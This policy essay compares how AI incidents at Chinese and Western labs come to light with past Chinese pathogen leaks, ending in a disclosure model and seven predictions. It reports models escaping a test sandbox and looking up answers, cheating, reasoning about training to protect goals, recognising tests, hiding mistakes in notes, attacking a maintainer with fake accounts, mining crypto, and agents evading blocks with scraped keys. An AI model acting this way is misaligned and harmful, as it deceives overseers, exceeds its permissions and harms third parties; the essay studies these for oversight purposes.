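Z.ai gave a similar warning two months earlier. On 14 August 2026 it announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards (Axios, 2026, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). Z.ai had no evident legal duty to do this, and delaying a release is a disadvantage in a fast-moving market.

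Researchers at Anthropic soon tested the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same attacks all failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic is an American competitor that has argued for restricting such models, so the researchers had an interest in the result, but GLM-5.3's weights are public and others can repeat the tests on it. On 17 September, an American government centre had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

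Z.ai's warning was therefore accurate and, judging by these results, two weeks did little to reduce the danger. More time might not have helped much either, because anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, were reading transcripts of routine tests when they noticed GLM-5.3 reasoning about its own training (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). The model sometimes considered that a bad action might be rewarded and so become more likely in later versions, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. Nothing in the tests mentioned training or future models.

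In the examples Højmark and Newman describe, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that training left those goals unchanged, and then pursue them after release. Højmark and Newman don't claim that GLM-5.3 did this, but they call the reasoning a necessary ingredient of such behavior.

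Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of the model's habit of working out what would earn a reward during reinforcement learning. They strongly urge developers who see such reasoning in training to disclose it publicly, and they want evaluators to study models throughout training, not just at the end. Z.ai holds the training transcripts. If the reasoning first appeared there, the company had evidence of it months before Apollo found it, but there is no evidence that anyone at Z.ai noticed.

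Irregular, a security company, added further findings at the end of October. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded at multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, broke its instructions.

If the weights came out on schedule around 28 August, the American government's assessment followed about 20 days later, Anthropic's after 32 days, Apollo's after 48 and the report on Irregular's tests after 63. Four organisations abroad examined the model in about two months without needing its developer's permission, a kind of scrutiny no vaccine plant has ever had.

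### Kimi K3 and the limits of outside tests

The August disclosure about Moonshot also came from outside the company. On 6 August 2026, the research firm Frontier Security announced that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a testing environment developed by Britain's AI safety institute (DealStreetAsia, *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*). The environment was supposed to cut the model off from the internet. According to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, the model exploited a configuration error and did no direct harm. Constantin reports that it used its internet access to look up the answers to the test.

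The testers' mistake made this possible, so it is weak evidence about Moonshot's own security. It does suggest that the model might have tried similar things in Moonshot's sandboxes, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

Outside tests are also becoming harder to interpret. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising that they were being tested to doing so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, outsiders will underestimate how badly it behaves in ordinary use.

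The table separates what the developers disclosed voluntarily from what others found. The last column shows whether someone with only the released model could have discovered each item.

| Disclosure | First made public by | Visible in the released model? |
|---|---|---|
| ROME's tunnel and mining in training | Developers | No |
| GLM-5.3's hacking ability | Developers | Yes |
| K3.1 Pro's stronger, unreleased version | Developers | No |
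| Kimi K3's escape from a test | Outsiders | Yes |
| GLM-5.3's weak safeguards | Outsiders | Yes |
| GLM-5.3's reasoning about training | Outsiders | Yes, but not when it began |
| GLM-5.3's broken instructions | Outsiders | Yes |

Only ROME is strictly an internal AI failure. The other cases are warnings about a model's abilities, or behaviour in tests run by outsiders. One case can't establish how often such failures happen or what share Chinese labs disclose, but it does show that researchers at a large Chinese company could publish an embarrassing failure when nothing visible outside the company forced them to.

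### American and British practice

Western developers also publish some of what they see in training. OpenAI has reported that, late in reinforcement learning, one of its models reasoned so elaborately about how it was being graded that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested. Apollo found something similar in GLM-5.3, but OpenAI was reporting on its own training runs.

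The most detailed recent account of an incident comes from a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

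These accounts came two to four months after the test. They identify the model and the month and report follow-up experiments, so they are much more useful than the few paragraphs about ROME. But the British institute deserves a little less credit than this comparison suggests, because its test had reached a stranger's project and the stranger might have noticed. ROME's developers could probably have kept quiet indefinitely.

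American law has a similar gap to China's. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It covers some cases without injury, such as a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The hypothetical model that borrowed 40 chips for six hours would probably not qualify there either. Still, the California law can require developers to report a model's behaviour, which the Chinese measures don't.

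Staff can also take concerns outside a company, which is at issue in a dispute at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), Korbak was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates models, and he replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

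Outsiders can't tell which side is right without seeing the messages. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. No similar dispute at a Chinese lab has become public. Perhaps none has happened, but a Chinese researcher would also have fewer independent evaluators to talk to and fewer newspapers willing to print the story.

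## What the leak record predicts for Chinese AI labs

As with the leaks, how soon the public hears about an AI failure probably depends on where the failure leaves evidence. The evidence may be only in the developer's logs, or it may be on somebody else's servers or in a model that anyone can download.

| Failure | Who notices first | Probable first admission | Late or never | Closest leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
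| No effect outside the lab | The developer's engineers or security team | The behaviour, in a technical report | Dates, number of episodes, mistakes by staff | Chongqing |
| Damage to someone else's systems | The victim, or outsiders who track AI agents | The event, then the source | Number of systems affected, earlier warnings | Lanzhou |
| Flaw in a released open-weight model | Outside testers | The flaw, usually by the testers | When the developer first saw it | Cutter's polio vaccine |

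### Failures that stay inside the lab

If a model in training uses its developer's chips overnight without permission and harms nobody, only the developer's staff can notice. The infections in Chongqing were similarly hard for outsiders to notice, because the workers had antibodies but felt well, and the public eventually learned of them from a journal article. The public also learned about ROME, the Alibaba-affiliated agent that mined cryptocurrency, from a technical report, published in December 2025. The news spread slowly, and more than two months later Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) still described the report as new.

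American companies have disclosed quite a few failures of this kind. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) lists 16 sets of AI incidents that companies, researchers and victims documented between February and September 2026. For nine of them, the developer was the only source. In one of those nine, OpenAI found instructions to conceal mistakes in notes that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote during training to help it continue long tasks. A monitor that covered 20% of the training samples caught this after six weeks. If OpenAI had kept quiet, outsiders would have had little chance of finding out.

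That is encouraging, but the list contains only failures that somebody made public, so it can't show what share of such failures companies disclose. It also includes no Chinese developers. ROME is still the only clear Chinese case, so it would be rash to assume that Chinese labs publish as much as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

A failure that stays inside an AI lab can still be serious. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that a company may use a model for AI research, and that a misaligned model could manipulate safety research. Nobody outside the company would be hurt at first, so there would be no victims to raise the alarm.

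### Failures that reach someone else's systems

Tencent had a small failure of this kind in 2026. Between 28 September and 8 October, AI agents on its cloud service repeatedly tried to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service, such as which entrances people use at parks and zoos. When Amap blocked routine requests, the agents sent requests through other websites and tried Amap keys they had found in public code. Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that looks for traces of stray AI agents, reported this on 14 October.

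Tencent admitted it two days later, according to The Straits Times' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026). The company said it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models and its own Hunyuan models weren't responsible. Swarmchasers provided the only count, 2,818 attempts.

So the event became public 16 days after the first known attempt, and Tencent's admission came on day 18. Lanzhou took months, but there too someone outside the responsible organisation raised the alarm before the organisation itself spoke. The resemblance isn't perfect, because Alibaba declined to comment even though Amap was the target, and volunteers with no connection to either company detected the attempts. The admission was also easy to make, since most of the attempts failed and Tencent could blame other companies' models. An attack by Hunyuan that destroyed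 a competitor's data would be much harder to admit.

The larger American case followed a similar course. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, between 10 and 12 July 2026. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Their paper, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argues that American state laws may not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

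Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI did not realise that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident until 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned that they no longer worked. That makes the delay look less like concealment than the headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* suggests. The more serious delay came earlier, after an internal team at OpenAI noticed worrying behaviour in late May and nobody responded adequately. The February fevers at the Beijing virology institute were the same sort of missed warning.

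Details came late in this case too. Three days after OpenAI's admission, neither company had given the exact date of the attack (Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026)). OpenAI later said that reviewing its logs would take months, and it has been notifying dozens of third parties. Anthropic first reported three incidents in which its models had reached real systems, then found a fourth when it checked again. A company that raises its count because it is still searching is much easier to forgive than officials who hold cases back, as they did in Lanzhou, but the two can be hard for outsiders to tell apart for months.

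The Tencent case is also a reason not to read much into the small number of reported Chinese incidents. A Reuters review of more than 200 documents, published on 30 September in AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), found no evidence that agents using Chinese models had independently escaped to the wider internet. It apparently didn't count Kimi K3's escape from a British test. By then, Tencent's agents had been trying to get into Amap for two days. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that incidents in China "might not be publicly reported". Chinese labs may instead have had fewer incidents. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers might need further advances before they encounter such cases. Both explanations may be partly right.

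### Flaws in a model that anyone can download

No Chinese leak resembles a dangerous flaw in an open-weight model. The closest case is Cutter's polio vaccine, which had already left the factory when doctors across the United States saw its harmful effects. Outsiders have found flaws in Chinese models just as easily. The China Media Project used simple tricks to get dangerous instructions from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max, and other testers soon found problems in GLM-5.3.

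A fast response helps less with AI models than it did in 1955, when Cutter could withdraw its vaccine, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already copied.

Outsiders will also struggle to find out when the developer first saw the problem. That information would be in the developer's training records. Similarly, nobody has identified the laboratory that the 1977 H1N1 influenza came from.

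### A simple model of how long failures stay hidden

Suppose a failure can become public through its victims, through insiders and the press, or through regulators. Give each route a constant monthly rate, *r*. The chance that one route has not revealed the failure after *t* months is exp(−*rt*). If the routes work independently, these chances multiply, so the rates add up:

chance that the failure is still hidden = exp(−*t* × sum of the rates)

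These rates are invented: 0.30 a month for victims (about a 1% chance each day), 0.10 for insiders and the press together, and 0.05 for regulators. They add up to 0.45. If a failure harms nobody outside the lab, the victims' rate is zero and the total falls to 0.15.

| Months since the failure | Still hidden, all routes | Still hidden, no victims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 86% |
| 3 | 26% | 64% |
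| 6 | 7% | 41% |
| 12 | 0.5% | 17% |

Half of the failures with victims become public within about six and a half weeks, but it takes more than four and a half months for half of those without victims to do so.

The model's long-run estimate of hidden failures is too low because it uses the same rate for all labs. Suppose half of the failures happen at open labs with a combined rate of 0.80, and half at secretive labs with a rate of 0.10. The average is still 0.45, but 42% of failures remain hidden after three months. After a year, 15% remain hidden, nearly all of them at secretive labs, compared with 0.5% in the simple version. Some failures may also leave no evidence and never be discovered.

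Real rates change over time. A victim is most likely to notice an attack in the first few days, before its logs expire, while an employee may feel free to talk only after changing jobs. The routes also affect one another. A victim's complaint can bring in reporters and regulators within hours, and one order from a censor could slow every route at once.

Officials may also know about a failure without publishing it, as in Harbin. The regulators' rate therefore has to measure how often regulators publish what they know, which may be much lower than how often they learn of a failure. The model also covers only whether the event is disclosed. Disclosure of the source and the scale would need separate rates, and judging by Lanzhou, the rate for scale would be far lower.

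### Where the comparison with pathogens breaks down

Lanzhou could test residents for antibodies more than a year after the release, regardless of what the plant did with its records. An AI company, though, may delete its logs, lose them by accident or never keep any. In July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt an internal service after an outage, which erased a message board its agents had been using there. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that the company running an agent also decides how to label an incident and when to report it.

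But surviving logs are far more informative than a blood test, because they can show what a model did minute by minute.

Agents that reach the internet also leave traces that their developer can't delete. Transluce, an independent research lab, searched public records of web scans and found agent activity of this kind from March 2026, when the earliest known case had been from May. Another group, Swarmchasers, began with data from a Reuters report on agents that had taken over a German wiki. One member told his own agent to search for the odd names and phrases those agents had used. The group has traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Searching for these traces is the closest equivalent to a neighbourhood blood test. It doesn't require the lab's permission, but it can't detect anything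 that stayed on the lab's own machines.

Doctors must also report certain infectious diseases, whoever is to blame, and a doctor at an unrelated hospital usually has no stake in where an infection came from. For general-purpose AI, only China and the European Union had incident-reporting mandates in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). But a company reporting its own failure has a stake in what it discloses, as the Lanzhou plant did. A victim's security staff would be the closest equivalent to the doctor, but they may see little reason to report an attack that failed.

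Private ownership could make disclosure more or less likely. The Beijing institute, the Harbin university and the Lanzhou plant all belonged to the state, so officials who disclosed those leaks were exposing the state's own negligence. Many AI labs are private, which gives officials more freedom to blame them. But a private company can also lose investors and customers, so it may hide more from officials. Competition should make disclosure more likely, because companies gain from their rivals' embarrassment. Yet Alibaba had a chance to embarrass Tencent and declined, and it may have done so because it worried about what others would find on its own servers.

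The most hopeful difference is that AI researchers gain from publishing strange results. A researcher whose agent starts mining cryptocurrency can write a paper that people want to read, while a virologist who catches SARS at work faces an investigation. Opportunities to publish are also growing. Monthly Chinese output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to the Beijing research group Concordia AI, cited in a Jewish World Review column.

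This incentive encourages researchers to disclose odd behaviour by models much more than mistakes by people. Researchers don't build careers on papers about a manager skipping a safety test to meet a launch date. Such mistakes normally come out through employees or investigators, and Reuters found that Chinese companies had not faced the public scrutiny or the calls from whistleblowers that American companies had. Human lapses are therefore the failures at Chinese labs most likely to stay hidden permanently.

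### Would Beijing learn quickly and act firmly?

The 2004 SARS outbreak is the best precedent for a firm response, because the authorities quickly closed the virology institute and the director of China CDC resigned. AI is much higher on the leadership's agenda than laboratory safety was then. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and that Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for systems of risk warning and emergency response.

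Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also found that Chinese officials were increasingly worried about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. In September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, said that models escaping from test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar statements. In one, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. MIRI, an American research institute, wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, so it has a strong incentive to look for promising signals.

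A plan that covers AI alongside epidemics gives officials a procedure to follow, which speeches do not. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as one that would probably kill dozens of people or do billions of dollars of damage, which matches the top tier of China's disaster-relief plan. Beijing would very likely act quickly against a company responsible for that.

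There is less reason to think Beijing would learn quickly. In 2004 it acted only after the nurse's positive test, more than ten weeks after the first fevers. Companies may not know about their own problems either, and they can't report results from tests they haven't run. A LessWrong post also titled *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests for dangerous capabilities at less than one in five, though this is one person's guess.

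Firm action may also reduce openness. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Xi will license, lock down or freely permit a Chinese model as capable as Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed Washington. If the government locked such models down, foreign testers would lose the access that has made GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 so easy to examine.

### Would rivalry make secrecy worse?

Rivalry between China and the United States gives both governments a reason to keep quiet about failures inside AI labs. A full account of a failure might reveal how capable an unreleased model is or what chips it ran on. Disclosing the chips would be awkward for Moonshot, given the White House's accusation about its chips.

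Past crises aren't reassuring. Elmgren and Koh note that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the US bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after military aircraft from the two countries collided in 2001. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, and their next round of AI talks is due in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). China's statement gave few details, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

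American politicians disagree about the value of a channel between the two governments. Senator James Lankford told Semafor that the two countries need to talk, while Senator Richard Blumenthal doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected intellectual property theft. Elmgren and Koh favour a channel and think both governments have begun to see the risks in a similar way. But they describe domestic incident reporting as underdeveloped in both countries, and Beijing can't report incidents it hasn't heard about. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose adding joint reviews after an incident. These would be more useful than a phone line, but much harder for either government to accept.

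At least one piece of evidence counts against the rivalry argument. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) looked for signs that China had tightened its rules on disclosing software flaws after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, an obvious time to do so because undisclosed flaws are useful for hacking. It found no change in the rules, no fall in published Chinese flaws and more independent researchers receiving credit for finding them. However, Chinese firms already disclosed fewer flaws than American ones, and VulDB, an independent database, issued 44% of the international catalogue's entries for Chinese flaws on behalf of researchers. Outsiders can inspect the products that contain software flaws, so the finding is reassuring about open-weight models but has little bearing on what happens during training.

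Rivalry also leads each country to publicise the other's failures. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) reported that China's Ministry of State Security published an article in September 2026 about the OpenAI agents that had taken over the German wiki. An American government centre had an equally good reason to test GLM-5.3. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) criticises both governments for arguing about who may have which models and neglecting what the models do. That criticism is largely fair, but competition also leads governments to fund a lot of testing.

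Rivalry probably makes Chinese labs and officials less willing to volunteer information, and foreigners more likely to find failures that leave evidence outside the labs. It should reduce disclosure most for serious failures inside the most advanced labs, where the strategic stakes are high and foreigners can see least. China's handling of Wuhan is a better guide to those failures than its handling of the 2004 Beijing leak.

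### Seven predictions

Four documented leaks are too few to justify much confidence in predictions about AI labs. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for small samples, gives a rough upper limit. It assumes that every possible frequency was equally likely before any cases were observed. Under this rule, a pattern that held in all four leaks has a (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%, chance of holding in the next case, and a pattern that held in three of the four has a 67% chance. Predictions that rest mainly on the leaks deserve somewhat lower probabilities, because AI labs differ from vaccine plants.

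Predictions 1, 2, 3 and 7 apply to the first suitable case after December 2026 and lapse if none arises by the end of 2028.

| | Prediction | What would count against it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | When a Chinese lab's model or agent intrudes on another organisation's systems, someone other than the lab makes it public first | The lab announces it first | 75% |
| 2 | When outsiders publicly name a Chinese lab and give evidence of such an intrusion, the lab admits the event within 14 days | Silence or a flat denial for 14 days | 65% |
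| 3 | The lab's first statement gives no count of affected systems, or a count that rises within six months | A full count that still stands six months later | 65% |
| 4 | By the end of 2027, another Chinese developer publishes an account of a model's unauthorised action in training that had no outside victim | No such account appears | 75% |
| 5 | Within 90 days of the release of the next Chinese model to lead the open-weight rankings, outsiders report a serious safety flaw that its developer had not disclosed | 90 days pass without such a report | 85% |
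| 6 | By the end of 2027, neither government confirms that China used the new channel to report a Chinese lab's failure before it was public | Either government confirms such a report | 90% |
| 7 | If an AI failure at a Chinese lab kills someone or costs more than 5 million yuan, and becomes public, the authorities announce a penalty within six months | Six months pass with no announced penalty | 60% |

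Prediction 1 fits all four leaks, because the responsible organisation was never the first to tell the public. It also fits the Tencent case. Its probability is below 83% because Anthropic announced its own models' intrusions, and a Chinese company might do the same so that it announces an intrusion before the volunteers do.

The second prediction is based on how quickly institutions answered published reports. They answered within two days in the Harbin, Lanzhou and Tencent cases, but the health ministry took about six weeks in 2004. The evidence for the third prediction is more mixed, because the first official totals in Beijing and Lanzhou were too low but Harbin's count of 28 was complete when it appeared.

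ROME is the only direct precedent for prediction 4. The growing number of Chinese safety papers makes a second case likely, and a year without one would suggest that companies had started screening what their researchers publish. Prediction 5 can exceed the ceiling because it doesn't depend on the leaks. Testers abroad already examine every leading Chinese model and usually find something.

In Beijing, Harbin and Lanzhou, the authorities announced some penalty within six months of the event becoming public. The Lanzhou plant lost its vaccine approvals in January 2020. No penalty is known in the Chongqing case. That would give 67% for prediction 7, but the government may be gentler with an AI company it regards as a strategic asset than with a maker of sheep vaccine.

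Prediction 6 is the most likely to hold and the least informative. Governments rarely volunteer bad news to a rival, and if China did use the channel, both sides might well keep the message confidential.
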